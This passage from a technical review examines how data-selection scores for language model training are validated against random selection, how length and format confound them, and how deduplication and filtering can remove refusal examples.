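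Batch averages can also hide the loss of rare but important data. Suppose two selections match except that refusals make up 4 per cent of one and are missing from the other. Batches of 128 would differ by about five examples, so their gradients could still align closely. None of the five target tasks in the LESSER study tests safety, so scores on those tasks might not reveal the missing refusals either. If two mathematics filters produce similar training signals for mathematics, that is a good reason to swap one for the other, but it is still worth checking what else the new filter removes.

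### The same ranking, different weights

Two scores that rank every example identically can still produce different training data when they are used as weights. Perplexity is the exponential of loss, so filtering by either one keeps the same examples if the number kept is the same. But weights proportional to loss are very different from weights proportional to perplexity, as five invented examples show.

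| Loss | Share of total weight, using loss | Share of total weight, using perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 1% |
| 2 | 13% | 3% |
| 3 | 20% | 9% |
| 4 | 27% | 23% |
| 5 | 33% | 64% |

The effective sample size estimates how many equally weighted examples would give an equally precise average:

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

The effective sample size is 5 if the five examples are weighted equally, 4.1 if they are weighted by loss and 2.1 if they are weighted by perplexity. The formula assumes that the examples are independent and equally noisy, so it is only a rough guide to what a model can learn from them.

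In a large pool, the effect can be severe. If losses are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, weighting by perplexity leaves an effective share of

n_eff / n = exp(−σ²).

With 100,000 examples, the effective sample size is about 37,000 if σ is 1 and about 1,800 if σ is 2. Most of the weight then goes to the examples with the highest losses, which are at particular risk of having wrong answers.

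Similarity scores have the same problem. Tran and colleagues compared cosine with Tanimoto similarity. For vectors of length 1, Tanimoto similarity equals cos / (2 − cos), so both scores rank pairs in the same order. Suppose a developer weights each example by 1 minus its similarity to its nearest neighbour, and two examples have nearest-neighbour cosines of 0.5 and 0.9. The first example gets 5 times the weight of the second with cosine, but 3.7 times with Tanimoto similarity.

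Even adding a constant to a score can change the weights. If each of the five losses were 10 higher, weighting by loss would give an effective sample size of 4.9 instead of 4.1, while weighting by perplexity would still give 2.1. Two scores with a rank correlation of 1 are therefore interchangeable for filtering to a fixed budget, but not necessarily for weighting.

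## Whether selection by these scores trains better models

A developer can test a selection score's criterion validity by training one model on examples selected using the score and another on the same amount of data selected some other way. Random selection is the usual comparison because it takes almost no work and roughly preserves the pool's mix of topics and formats.

### What a fair test needs

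Luck has a large effect on comparisons between selected and random data. In *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024) drew five random sets of 10,000 examples from OpenHermes, a public pool of about a million, and trained Llama-3-8B on each. The models' average benchmark scores ranged from 51.6 to 54.0, with a standard deviation of 0.9. If a selector were compared with only one of these sets, its measured advantage could differ by up to 2.4 points depending on the set. If results from selected and random sets both vary this much, each method needs about seven runs before a 1-point difference equals two standard errors. Some selectors always return the same examples, so repeating them varies only the training seed, which controls details such as the order of the data.

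The two sides of a comparison should also have equal numbers of tokens, but most studies fix the number of examples. OpenHermes examples average 354 tokens and WildChat examples average 1,142, so selections of 10,000 examples with those averages would contain 3.5 million and 11.4 million tokens. Cui, Cui and colleagues (2026) add in *H-MSAE* that many pipelines pack short examples together into long sequences, so length also determines how many training steps a model gets. With sequences of 4,096 tokens and batches of 128, one pass would take about 7 steps for the shorter selection and 22 for the longer one.

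A test of selection by these scores should cover more than one data pool and more than one base model. Instruction-tuned models make poor starting points because their developers rarely disclose the alignment data. Kim and Kim found that Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 complied with about 70 per cent of clearly harmful requests, while other instruction-tuned models behaved very differently.

General benchmarks can't show whether a filter has removed the refusals from a pool, so evaluations should also measure safety. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) reports two rates, one for complying with harmless requests that sound dangerous and one for responding safely. A model that refused everything would score 0 on the first and 100 on the second. The study trained every model with a single seed. Honesty needs its own test, such as whether a model admits when it doesn't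 know an answer and still answers the questions it can. Developers should measure these outcomes together, as *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) shows. Training a model to refuse harmful requests, and then to decline questions beyond its knowledge, produced high refusal rates but substantially reduced its general ability and the accuracy of its answers. Training in the opposite order preserved both ability and accuracy.

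Random selection can miss rare safety data. If one kind of refusal makes up 1 in 5,000 examples, a random sample of 10,000 contains two of them on average, and about 14 per cent of such samples contain none. Sampling each safety category separately avoids this.

### Selectors against random draws in 2024

Xia, Yu and colleagues tested six selectors on OpenHermes and on 440,000 English conversations from WildChat. Besides LESS and IFD, they tested SelectIT, which uses a model's own ratings and its confidence in them, and cross-entropy, which favours responses with a high total loss. DiverseEvol repeatedly adds examples far from those already chosen, and ZIP selects text that compresses poorly because it contains little repetition. Each selector picked 10,000 examples. The table gives the average score on tests of reasoning, mathematics, code, knowledge and instruction following.

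| Selection | OpenHermes, Qwen2-7B | OpenHermes, Llama-3-8B | WildChat, Qwen2-7B | WildChat, Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five random draws | 57.0 to 59.3 | 51.6 to 54.0 | 58.5 to 59.6 | 52.8 to 54.4 |
| LESS | 55.5 | 50.8 | 53.8 | 53.5 |
| IFD | 55.1 | 48.7 | 57.4 | 53.1 |
| SelectIT | 58.0 | 51.8 | 58.7 | 51.2 |
| Cross-entropy | 54.0 | 47.6 | 60.4 | 54.1 |
| DiverseEvol | 59.6 | 53.5 | 59.7 | 52.1 |
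| ZIP | 58.8 | 52.9 | 60.5 | 54.6 |

If a selector were equivalent to one more random draw, it would have a one in six chance of beating all five random draws and the same chance of losing to all five. About four of the 24 results would then fall above the random range and about four below it. The actual counts are five above and ten below. The results in each column are not independent, because they share the same random draws, but they show no sign of a general advantage for selection.

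The study put LESS at a disadvantage by giving it 1,000 random examples from the pool instead of examples of a target task. The average counts the instruction-following benchmark twice, under strict and lenient marking, so that benchmark makes up a third of the average. The study's significance test found no selector better than random, but it appears to pool scores from benchmarks of very different difficulty, which would hide even a gain of several points.

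Xia, Yu and colleagues then grouped OpenHermes into clusters and took the highest-scoring examples from each. This improved six of eight results, with selection by cross-entropy gaining 3.2 points on Qwen and 4.9 on Llama. But none of the eight reached the average of the random draws, so spreading the selection across clusters mainly reduced the harm from selecting by score. Choosing by length within clusters beat the random average by 3.2 and 2.2 points on Llama, while on Qwen one result was 0.1 points above it and the other 0.6 below. The budget limited the number of examples, not tokens, so the length-based selections probably also contained more tokens.

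In *Chasing Random*, Diddee and Ippolito (2024) also varied the number of examples selected. They trained the original LLaMA-7B on 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 examples from four smaller pools, selected using IFD, DEITA, response length and grades from GPT-3.5. On AlpacaEval, where a language model compares two answers, only DEITA beat random selection consistently. On Dolly, a pool of 15,000 human-written examples, IFD was the best selector at 5,000 examples and the worst at 10,000. They used 300 AlpacaEval questions, so a win rate near 50 per cent has a standard error of about 3 points, and some such reversals may be due to chance.

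The ranking of selectors also changed with the benchmark. Random selection came last on MMLU but was competitive on an average of seven tasks. Results on AlpacaEval and IFEval, which checks whether answers obey explicit requirements, were weakly related at the smallest budget and almost negatively related at the largest. Han and Huang later also found that IFD beat DEITA on AlpacaEval 2 but did worse on a reasoning benchmark.

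As a control in *Chasing Random*, Diddee and Ippolito also trained models on random examples from the data that no selector had chosen. These models did worse than the others in most tests, so the scores may contain some information about which examples are useful. But one selector took the longest responses, which left shorter ones in the unchosen data, and that difference in length could also explain the result.

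Selection can also cost more than it saves. Diddee and Ippolito estimated that scoring the 52,000 examples in Alpaca cost $111 with IFD and $34 with DEITA, compared with about $16 to train on all of them. A developer who reuses the scores for many models could still save money.

### Difficulty scores and coverage

Pandia and colleagues tested five difficulty scores: perplexity, confidence, variability, VoG and PVI. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B on the hardest 1 to 75 per cent of three multiple-choice datasets. Random selection was consistently competitive and often the best method. With both models, variability was the best difficulty score on questions about social situations and VoG was the best on the other two datasets, so a score's usefulness depended more on the data than on the model. In most cases, performance levelled off by the time the selection reached half the data,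 and the choice of examples hardly mattered after that.

They suspected that hard examples came from a narrow part of the pool. To measure this, they embedded every example using the model's last hidden state, grouped the embeddings into clusters and compared the share of each cluster in the pool (P) with its share in the selection (Q). The Jensen–Shannon divergence is

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where M = (P + Q)/2.

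Lower divergence means better coverage of the pool. If a pool has two equal clusters, an evenly split selection has a divergence of 0, one with 90 per cent from one cluster has 0.10, and one taken entirely from a single cluster has 0.22. Random selection always had the lowest average divergence. Across the six combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between divergence and accuracy was between −0.71 and −0.90.

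These correlations probably overstate the importance of coverage, because they combine selections of different sizes. A selection containing 75 per cent of a pool can't have a divergence above 0.10, while one containing 1 per cent can reach 0.67. Larger selections also tend to train more accurate models, so the correlation would be negative even if coverage made no difference. Comparing methods using selections of the same size would remove this problem. Pandia and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't established causation.

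A more direct test was to select for coverage and train on the result. The data was divided into as many clusters as there were examples to select, and one example was taken at random from each. On the multiple-choice datasets, this did about as well as random selection. Taking the example with the highest perplexity from each cluster didn't improve results, and it reduced accuracy when few examples were selected.

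They then trained OLMo 2 7B using 50,000 examples from the Tülu 3 mixture, which covers many more kinds of task. The table shows the smallest and largest selections.

| Selection | MMLU (knowledge): 1% | 25% | BBH (reasoning): 1% | 25% | HumanEval (code): 1% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VoG | 61.0 | 61.2 | 45.7 | 48.3 | 30.5 | 32.3 |
| Variability | 61.6 | 61.9 | 7.5 | 47.9 | 14.9 | 30.6 |
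| Perplexity | 61.6 | 61.7 | 11.5 | 48.3 | 6.5 | 31.4 |
| Confidence | 61.7 | 62.1 | 45.2 | 48.0 | 15.7 | 29.5 |
| Random | 60.9 | 61.7 | 47.4 | 48.2 | 30.8 | 37.5 |
| Coverage | 61.6 | 62.6 | 48.6 | 48.4 | 30.5 | 40.2 |
| All 50,000 examples | 62.2 | 62.2 | 48.5 | 48.5 | 45.9 | 45.9 |

The losses from selecting by difficulty scores are much larger than any of the gains. With 500 examples, selection by perplexity scored 11.5 on the reasoning test and 6.5 on code, compared with 47.4 and 30.8 for random selection. The same 500 examples did no harm on MMLU, so a developer who looked only at that benchmark would have missed the problem.

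Coverage beat random selection in 11 of 15 comparisons over five budgets, tied once and lost three times. Its average advantage was less than 1 point on each benchmark, and at the 5 per cent budget it scored 4.7 points lower than random selection on code. Pandia and colleagues conclude that coverage matters more as a pool becomes more varied. The Tülu 3 results fit that conclusion, but the differences are so small that the comparisons need repeating with more seeds.

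### When selection beats random

Cui and colleagues selected data from the full Tülu 3 pool of 939,000 examples. Their selector, H-MSAE, learns a hierarchy of broad and narrow concepts from embeddings, then adds the examples that contribute most to concepts the selection lacks. It weights each example by DEITA's quality score. That score favours short examples, so H-MSAE also limits how many examples can come from each range of lengths. At three model sizes, Qwen3 models trained on 50,000 examples chosen by H-MSAE outperformed those trained on randomly selected examples or the full pool. The gains over other selectors were clearest on benchmarks with subjective grading.

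This is good evidence for the combination, but it doesn't validate the quality score alone. Cui and colleagues also derive an equation in which the expected benefit of a selection rises with its average quality and its diversity. The equation defines both in terms of gradients, and Cui and colleagues note that nobody has proved that DEITA's score or their own concepts approximate these gradient-based quantities.

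*Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence* (2026) compared its own selector with random selection and seven rivals, using the same budget of 10,000 examples and the same training settings. The new selector had the best average in all six combinations of pool and model. Its largest advantage over training on all the data, 4.9 points, came on a noisy pool. These results may differ from the 2024 results partly because researchers usually know how to tune their own method better than its rivals. The pools may also matter, because selection can help more when many examples are bad.

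Selection should also help when the pool differs from the task the developer cares about. *Train on Validation (ToV)* (2025) used a small validation set from the target task to select 8,192 examples, and achieved lower test loss than random selection. The improvement was small when the pool and the target came from the same dataset. In that case a random sample already has the right mix, which helps explain why random selection is hard to beat on general benchmarks. The study measured loss, which does not always predict how good a model's answers are.

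### Scoring the diversity of a whole dataset

Most diversity measures score a selected dataset as a whole. *Measuring Data Diversity for Instruction Tuning* tested 11 of them on, by its own count, 53 datasets of 10,000 examples each, and proposed a new one, NovelSum. The researchers built most of the datasets by applying different selection strategies to one pool of 396,000 examples, without a quality filter. They trained LLaMA-3-8B on each dataset and combined its MT-Bench and AlpacaEval results into one performance score. They repeated the work with 25 datasets and Qwen-2.5-7B.

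| Measure | What a high value means | Correlation with performance, LLaMA | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type-token ratio | Few repeated words within each example | −0.27 | −0.30 |
| Facility location | Every pool example has a close match in the selection | 0.77 | 0.08 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | Selected examples are far from their closest neighbours | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Partition entropy | The selection is spread evenly over the pool's clusters | 0.86 | 0.63 |
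| Cluster inertia | Examples are far from the centres of their clusters | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| NovelSum | Examples differ from their neighbours, especially in dense regions | 0.97 | 0.90 |

(Each figure is the average of a linear and a rank correlation.)

NovelSum adds up the novelty of every example in the dataset. The novelty of example i is

v(i) = Σⱼ (1 / rankᵢ(j))^α · σ(j)^β · d(i, j),

where d is the distance between two embeddings and rankᵢ(j) is 1 for the nearest example, 2 for the next and so on. The density σ(j) is high if j has many close neighbours in the full pool. It is there because two mathematics problems can have similar embeddings and still teach different things. Suppose an example has three neighbours at distances of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.6, all with a density of 1. With α = 1, its novelty is 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.5. If the nearest neighbour became an exact duplicate, novelty would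 fall by 20 per cent, whereas a plain sum of the distances would fall by only 9 per cent.

The 53 datasets provide much less evidence than 53 independent datasets would. For LLaMA, the appendix lists 20 variants, most of them repeated three times, plus three runs of the researchers' own selector. The total is 53 only if those three runs are counted, although the researchers say they left them out of the correlations. Eight of the 20 variants, accounting for 24 runs, consist of a few examples copied many times, in the extreme case one example copied 10,000 times. Almost any sensible measure will give such datasets a low score, and models trained on them perform badly, so including them raises the correlations.

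Developers are more likely to choose between strategies such as clustering and random selection. Five of the strategies draw distinct examples from the main pool and have published performance averages for both models. Across these five, NovelSum's linear correlation with performance is 0.79 on LLaMA and 0.78 on Qwen, while facility location's is 0.02 and −0.83. Five points are too few for a precise estimate, but they suggest that facility location's 0.77 came from the gap between very poor datasets and reasonable ones. On Qwen, the strategy that picks examples as far apart as possible performed best of the five but had the lowest facility location value of all.

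The researchers also designed NovelSum after studying where the other measures failed on the LLaMA datasets, then reported its correlation on those same datasets. That correlation depends heavily on the settings. It is 0.97 with α = 1 and β = 0.5, but 0.55 with α = 0, 0.81 with α = 2 and 0.76 with β = 1. Qwen provides a partial check because its embeddings and training results are different, but the pool, the strategies and the benchmarks stayed the same. A stronger test would keep the settings fixed and use a new pool with no copied datasets.

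NovelSum was also used to select training data, which is closer to a criterion test. Over three runs, LLaMA models trained on the selected data averaged 6.47 on MT-Bench and 78.1 on AlpacaEval, compared with 6.18 and 75.5 for random selection. A single run's AlpacaEval score has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the gain is encouraging but modest.

High correlations are easy to find in small collections of datasets. *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.973 between a new diversity score and accuracy on school mathematics across seven synthetic datasets. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.82 to nearly 1. Fidelity, or closeness to a reference dataset, had a correlation of −0.67, which the paper treats as no significant relationship. The interval for fidelity runs from −0.95 to 0.17, so the data can't rule out a strong negative relationship.

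*From Macro to Micro* (2025) found that response length predicted performance better (0.73) than the entropy of the responses (0.58) or any measure of instruction diversity, the best of which was Self-BLEU (0.42). Self-BLEU normally rises as texts become more alike, so unless the study reversed its sign, less varied instructions went with better performance.

### Dataset scores in OpenDataArena

*OpenDataArena* has far more datasets, and response length is one of the scores whose correlation with results depends on the subject. Another is a model's estimate of whether an instruction needs step-by-step reasoning, which had a correlation of 0.54 with results on code and −0.69 with results on mathematics. Clearer instructions correlated with worse results on mathematics (−0.51). Scores for the instruction alone mostly had weak or negative correlations with results, while scores that also covered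 the response, such as correctness, generally had positive ones.

These comparisons don't control for dataset size, which ranges from about 800 examples to more than a million. The datasets also differ in age, subject and the model that wrote the responses. A negative correlation for clarity doesn't mean that making an instruction less clear would help. Competition problems, for example, may get low clarity scores but come with long, careful solutions, which would then explain the results.

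*OpenDataArena* also ranked 23 datasets twice, once by the performance of Qwen2.5 models trained on them and once by that of Qwen3 models. The two rankings correlated at 0.90 for mathematics, 0.35 for science, 0.28 for code and −0.32 for general tasks. With only 23 datasets, the negative correlation could be due to chance. Some of the disagreement may also come from different training settings, since the published settings list only a long-reasoning configuration for Qwen3 but include a separate one for ordinary data for Qwen2.5. Even so, a score validated on one model's results in code or general tasks may not predict another model's results.

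### Useful scores with the wrong name, and valid scores that don't help

Suppose a "depth" score has no connection with performance except through response length, and its correlation with length is 0.8. Its correlation with performance is then the product of the two links. With *OpenDataArena*'s figures for length, this gives

mathematics: 0.8 × 0.81 = 0.65

code: 0.8 × (−0.29) = −0.23.

The score would be useful for mathematics, but a developer who relied on its name and used it to select code data would probably get worse data than by selecting at random. NovelSum could have a similar weakness. Its density factor gives more weight to examples in crowded regions, which the researchers associate with mathematics and code, so part of its success may come from favouring those subjects.

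A score can also measure its construct accurately and still select poor training data, if the construct isn't what the model needs. For example, suppose a pool contains 900 hard mathematics problems and 100 easy refusals. Selecting the hardest tenth with a perfect measure of difficulty would leave out every refusal, so the model wouldn't learn to refuse from the selected data.

H-MSAE's objective discourages selecting too many examples on one concept by giving each additional example less weight. In a simplified version, t examples on a concept contribute t^γ, with γ between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.5, 100 examples on one concept contribute 10, while 50 on each of two concepts contribute about 14.1 in total. A selector can therefore increase the total by choosing a slightly lower-scoring example from a neglected concept.

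A valid difficulty score can also pick problems that are too hard for a particular model to learn from. LIMO is a set of 817 hard mathematics problems meant to teach reasoning with very little data. *OpenDataArena* found that training on LIMO lowered the mathematics score of Llama 3.1, a weaker base model than the Qwen models in the comparison. If half the pool is already enough to reach full performance, as in the multiple-choice datasets, no score can help much at that budget.

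### Safety outcomes

Safety results are scarce. *OpenDataArena* has no safety benchmarks yet, though its developers plan to add tests of preference data. A short search found no study that selected alignment data using these scores and then measured refusal, over-refusal and honesty together.

The closest experiment tests how well safety training survives later fine-tuning. In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) started with 7,774 harmful prompts and Llama-2-7B-Chat's responses to them. They measured how similar each example was to the data for a later task, using the cosine between a chat model's last hidden states. They then trained base models on general conversations plus the 5,000 most similar safety examples, the 5,000 least similar or a random 5,000, and fine-tuned each model on the later task. The table gives the percentage of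 responses on a safety benchmark that were harmful after this fine-tuning.

| Model and later task | Most similar | Random | Least similar | All 7,774 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, 100 list-style questions | 74.3 | 72.7 | 71.7 | 69.7 |
| 7B, 100 harmful examples | 67.0 | 66.7 | 69.7 | 64.0 |
| 7B, general instructions | 44.7 | 41.3 | 39.7 | 32.3 |
| 7B, summaries | 39.0 | 36.7 | 35.7 | 29.7 |
| 13B, 100 list-style questions | 70.3 | 69.7 | 67.3 | 67.7 |
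| 13B, 100 harmful examples | 80.7 | 78.3 | 76.3 | 73.3 |
| 13B, general instructions | 52.8 | 53.3 | 48.7 | 38.0 |
| 13B, summaries | 80.3 | 76.3 | 70.0 | 53.3 |

Models trained on the least similar safety data did better than those trained on the most similar in seven of eight comparisons, the exception being the 7B model fine-tuned on harmful examples. With subsets of 1,000 examples, they did better in all eight. Random selection usually fell between the two, but it did worst of the three with general instructions on the 13B model. Hsiung and colleagues give the largest difference as 10.33 points, although their results for 1,000 examples include one of 11.66.

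Some of the gap on the larger model existed before the later fine-tuning. Averaged over the four tasks, the 13B models gave harmful responses 16.7 per cent of the time after safety training on the most similar data and 10.3 per cent after the least similar. Subtracting that 6.4-point difference from the 10-point gap for summaries would leave only about 4 points as a difference in how well the safety training lasted. The 7B models started almost equal, at 7.0 and 6.7 per cent, so their smaller gaps are better evidence of how well it lasted.

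It is also unclear whether a low similarity score reflects a difference in content or in format. When Hsiung and colleagues clustered the Alpaca dataset using hidden states, the groups corresponded to question formats, such as requests for lists. Scoring the same safety examples rewritten in several formats would show how much format alone affects the score.

The last column shows that keeping all 7,774 safety examples gave fewer harmful responses than keeping only the least similar 5,000 in seven of the eight rows, and 0.3 points more in the other. For summaries on the 13B model, choosing the least similar 5,000 examples instead of the most similar cut harmful responses by 10 points, and keeping the remaining 2,774 as well cut them by another 17.

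## Keeping, correcting, combining or dropping a measure

After testing a score, a developer must decide whether to keep it, correct it, combine it with other measures or drop it. In the table below, a score "converges" if it agrees more with other measures of its construct than with measures of other constructs. It "predicts" if data selected with it trains better models than randomly selected data does.

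| Result | What the pipeline's owner may claim | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Converges and predicts | The score measures its construct, and selecting by it helped this model with this pool and budget. | Keep it, and retest after changes. |
| Converges but doesn't predict | The score measures its construct. | Use it to describe the pool or check its balance, not to filter for better training. |
| Predicts but doesn't converge | Selecting by this number helped in the setting tested. | Rename it, and look for a simpler property that explains the gain. |
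| Does neither | Nothing | Drop it and select at random within each category. |

A deduplication score that does no better than random removal may still be worth keeping if the aim is to save computation without losing content. Concluding that a measure doesn't predict training results also requires training runs that could have detected a worthwhile gain.

Response length often predicts training results without agreeing with other measures of "quality". *OpenDataArena* found that longer responses went with better mathematics results, and one of the strongest datasets has responses averaging more than 14,000 tokens. A developer can reasonably use length to choose mathematics data, as long as they label the measure as length rather than quality.

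### Renaming a score after what it tracks

In *How Output Format Confounds Data Quality and Capability in Instruction Tuning*, Gan, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested effective rank and nuclear norm, the two gradient statistics that earlier work had proposed as a common basis for several quality scores. They corrupted clean data by shuffling labels, mismatching content or changing only the answer format. Across three models, the two statistics scored 0.40 to 0.59 at separating clean from corrupted data, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Effective rank perfectly separated a naturally dirty dataset from its cleaned version, but it did so by tracking response length, and the sample size was only eight.

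Gan and colleagues also tested a score that compares how an example's gradient changes between answer formats with how the target task's gradient changes. On one model it separated clean from corrupted data at 0.79, as a measure of quality might, but it responded much more to format than to wrong labels. The average match between data and its own target task fell from 0.978 to 0.365 when only the format changed, and only to 0.971 when the labels were wrong. Their plan, written before they ran the test, called the score an "interface-fit detector", so other developers can tell from the name that they shouldn't use it to find wrong answers.

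### Correcting for length or source

If length or source contaminates a score, the simplest correction is to compare examples only with similar ones.

1. Divide the pool by source, then divide each source into bands of response length.
2. Rank the examples by score within each band.
3. Select the same share of each band.
4. Compare the trained model with one trained on random examples drawn from the same bands.

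With 600 short examples, 400 long ones and a budget of 10 per cent, this selects 60 short and 40 long examples even if the score favours long ones. If the length bands are narrow, any advantage over the matched random set must come from something other than the mix of lengths. The drawback is that a source full of errors keeps its share of the data, so a developer should remove such sources first.

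*MADS* (2026), which selects data using the complexity of a model's activations, made this kind of matched comparison. It gave its random set the same distribution of instruction lengths as its own selection, and concluded that the method picks better long instructions, not merely long ones. Complexity also still predicted which instructions the method selected after controlling for length. This second result is weaker evidence because it shows that the method does more than filter by length, but not that complexity is useful.

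Regression is an alternative when bands would be too small. Wang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection*, studied methods that keep the reasoning with the highest average log probability per token under a model. These methods favour responses with long steps, because the first token of a step is usually hard to predict and a long step averages its low probability with more tokens. If the first token has a log probability of −6 and every other token −0.4, an 8-token step averages −1.1 and a 60-token step −0.49, although the steps are equally predictable after their first token.

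The correction works as follows:

1. For each response, calculate the average log probability of all tokens (s), of the tokens that begin a step (f) and of the other tokens (d). Also record the share of tokens that begin a step (Z).
2. Fit s = β₁f + β₂d + γZ + error across the pool by least squares.
3. Replace s with s − γZ.
4. Select by the corrected score, and check that selected and rejected responses now have similar step lengths.

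The fitted γ was −0.68, so a response with Z = 0.12 gains 0.08 and one with Z = 0.02 gains 0.01. Wang and colleagues also treat it as meaningful that β₁ (0.066) is far smaller than β₂ (0.944), but the difference follows mostly from the definition s = Z·f + (1 − Z)·d, because few tokens begin a step and Z is therefore small.

They report an average gain of about 9 points over the best earlier method of this type. As a control, they also selected the responses with the lowest corrected scores. The table gives accuracy on four mathematics tests, averaged over four models trained on answers to the same 800 problems.

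| Responses selected | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Highest uncorrected score | 40.5 |
| Lowest corrected score | 50.6 |
| Highest corrected score | 54.1 |

About three-quarters of the improvement remained when the corrected score's ranking was reversed. Most of the benefit therefore came from removing a harmful preference in the original score, which had also selected too many responses from a single source model. The main results don't include a comparison with random selection, so they don't show how much the corrected score improves on it.

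Developers can use human ratings to decide how much of the effect of length to remove. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial that uses simulated ratings of language learners' requests, regresses the difference between model and human ratings on length. Length correlated at 0.38 with the human ratings and 0.56 with the model ratings, and the model ratings rose 0.23 points more than the human ratings for each standard deviation of length (9.5 words). A developer could subtract 0.46 points from the model's rating of a response 19 words longer than average and keep the part of the length effect that also appears in human ratings. High reliability had not revealed this bias, so the tutorial recommends repeating the checks after every correction.

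Corrections can also fail on new data. *One Bias After Another* (2026) applied a length correction for reward models to a benchmark outside the data used to build the correction. For one model, the correlation between length and reward rose from 0.37 to 0.44, and for three others it didn't change significantly.

### Requiring more evidence before deletion

Deletion is harder to justify than weighting, because the model never sees what the filter removes. One safeguard is to delete an example only if two methods both call it a duplicate. If each method wrongly flags a share p of distinct pairs, and their errors correlate at φ, both are wrong with probability

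p² + φ·p(1 − p).

If two measures are each wrong in 5 per cent of cases, both are wrong in 0.25 per cent of cases when their errors are unrelated, but in 2.6 per cent when the correlation between their errors (φ) is 0.5. Because two embedding models are more likely to make the same errors, they would give less protection than two different kinds of method.

A rule that requires two methods to agree also misses any duplicate that either method misses. Word-pair overlap missed nearly all the paraphrases in RedundantQA, so requiring its agreement would miss them too. Based on the same results, requiring the MiniLM embedding and the gradient measure to agree could find at most 47.9 per cent of the true matches, with at most 5.8 per cent false matches.

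*CuraWeb* accumulates evidence from several matches instead. It groups web documents into clusters by embedding, and each close match adds penalty points to a document. Once the total reaches 10, the software deletes the document. (A strict cut-off still settles the closest matches within a batch.) One match at 0.995 adds 8 points, so the document survives unless it has another match. Three of the seven similarity ranges show the effect:

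| Cosine | Points per match | False positives, single match | False positives, accumulated points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99–1.00 | 8 | 37.5% | 28.03% |
| 0.95–0.96 | 5 | 54.5% | 29.70% |
| 0.90–0.92 | 2 | 85.0% | 44.37% |

These improvements may be overstated. Two matches at 5 points each reach the target, and 0.545² is 0.2970. Five matches at 2 points each also reach it, and 0.85⁵ is 0.4437. Both products equal the published rates exactly, which suggests that the rates come from multiplying error probabilities as if the matches were independent, not from counting mistakes. All the matches come from one embedding model, so a feature that causes one error can cause others.

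The point system could delete too many refusals. Suppose 40 refusals share a stock sentence but have different rationales, and every pair has a cosine of 0.91. A fixed cut-off of 0.95 would keep all 40. If the software processed them one at a time, the point system would keep five and delete 35, because each of the first five would add 2 points to every refusal after it. It would be safer to accumulate evidence from different kinds of measure than from many neighbours.

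*VL-Dedup* (2026) trains a classifier on labelled pairs of image-caption records to combine 11 features, including embedding similarity, image fingerprints and exact equality of captions. It converts the classifier's output into a calibrated probability that two records show the same thing, and it limits the size of each cluster so that chains of matches can't grow indefinitely. A version for alignment data could combine word overlap, embeddings and predictive similarity.

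Developers can also postpone the decision. The software behind *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), a collection of Portuguese web text, can keep every duplicate and simply record the identity and size of its cluster. A developer who later found refusals missing from a selection could then restore them without searching the pool again.

### Three ways to combine scores

Correlated scores can count the same property several times. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Selection of LLM Fine-Tuning Data Based on Orthogonal Rules*, had GPT-4 write 50 rules for judging data and a smaller model score 10,000 texts by each. They measured the overlap within a set of r rules as

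ρ = (1/r) √(Σ Cᵢⱼ²),

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different rules and Cᵢⱼ is their correlation. If every pair of ten rules correlates at 0.3, ρ is 0.28. They used a random procedure that favours dissimilar rules to pick ten, averaged the ten scores and sampled 20,000 texts, giving higher-scoring texts a better chance.

Models trained on the selected texts beat those trained on random texts by 9.6 points on film reviews, 2.7 on medicine, 2.6 on mathematics and 9.9 on code. The gap on code is partly due to random texts lowering the original model's score from 45.4 to 38.7, while the selected texts raised it to 48.6. The procedure for picking rules is flawed because it compares raw scores without subtracting their averages. Two unrelated rules with a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.2 would have a cosine of 0.92 and look almost identical. The procedure still found sets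 of rules that were less correlated than randomly chosen ones.

In ODiS, the method in *Learning from the Best, Differently*, a GPT model rates texts on 11 qualities, and principal component analysis combines the ratings into uncorrelated weighted sums, called components. ODiS then takes the top texts on each of the first four components. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on these texts averaged 65.97 on five benchmarks, against 63.20 for random selection. Using four components also worked better than selecting only by the first, which gave 57.05.

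Zhuang, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-rater*, chose weights by their effect on training. Their method works in four steps:

1. Draw random weights for 25 quality scores and select data by the weighted sum.
2. Train a very small model on the selection and measure its loss on validation text. Repeat with 256 sets of weights.
3. Fit a regression that predicts the loss from the weights.
4. Search many new sets of weights, average those with the lowest predicted losses and use the result to select data for the full model.

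| Selection for a 1.3-billion-parameter model | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|
| Random | 43.78 |
| Plain average of 25 scores | 44.65 |
| Best single score (educational value) | 46.16 |
| Fitted weights | 47.01 |

The gain over random selection was 1.73 points with a 3.3-billion-parameter model and 3.12 with a 7.2-billion-parameter one. Fitting the weights took little computation, but scoring the text took 1.4 times as much as training the 1.3-billion-parameter model.

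For a developer who cares only about results, Meta-rater has the most direct justification, because training outcomes determine its weights. But the weights don't show what makes data good, because some of the 25 scores correlate above 0.95, and moving weight between two such scores would hardly change the selection. All three methods selected from web text, and two of them only for pretraining, so their gains may not carry over to instruction-response examples or preference pairs.

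### Why uncorrelated scores can still be invalid

Suppose redundancy (c) and length (z) are independent, normally distributed and have a variance of 1. Define two new scores:

u = (c + z)/√2 and v = (c − z)/√2.

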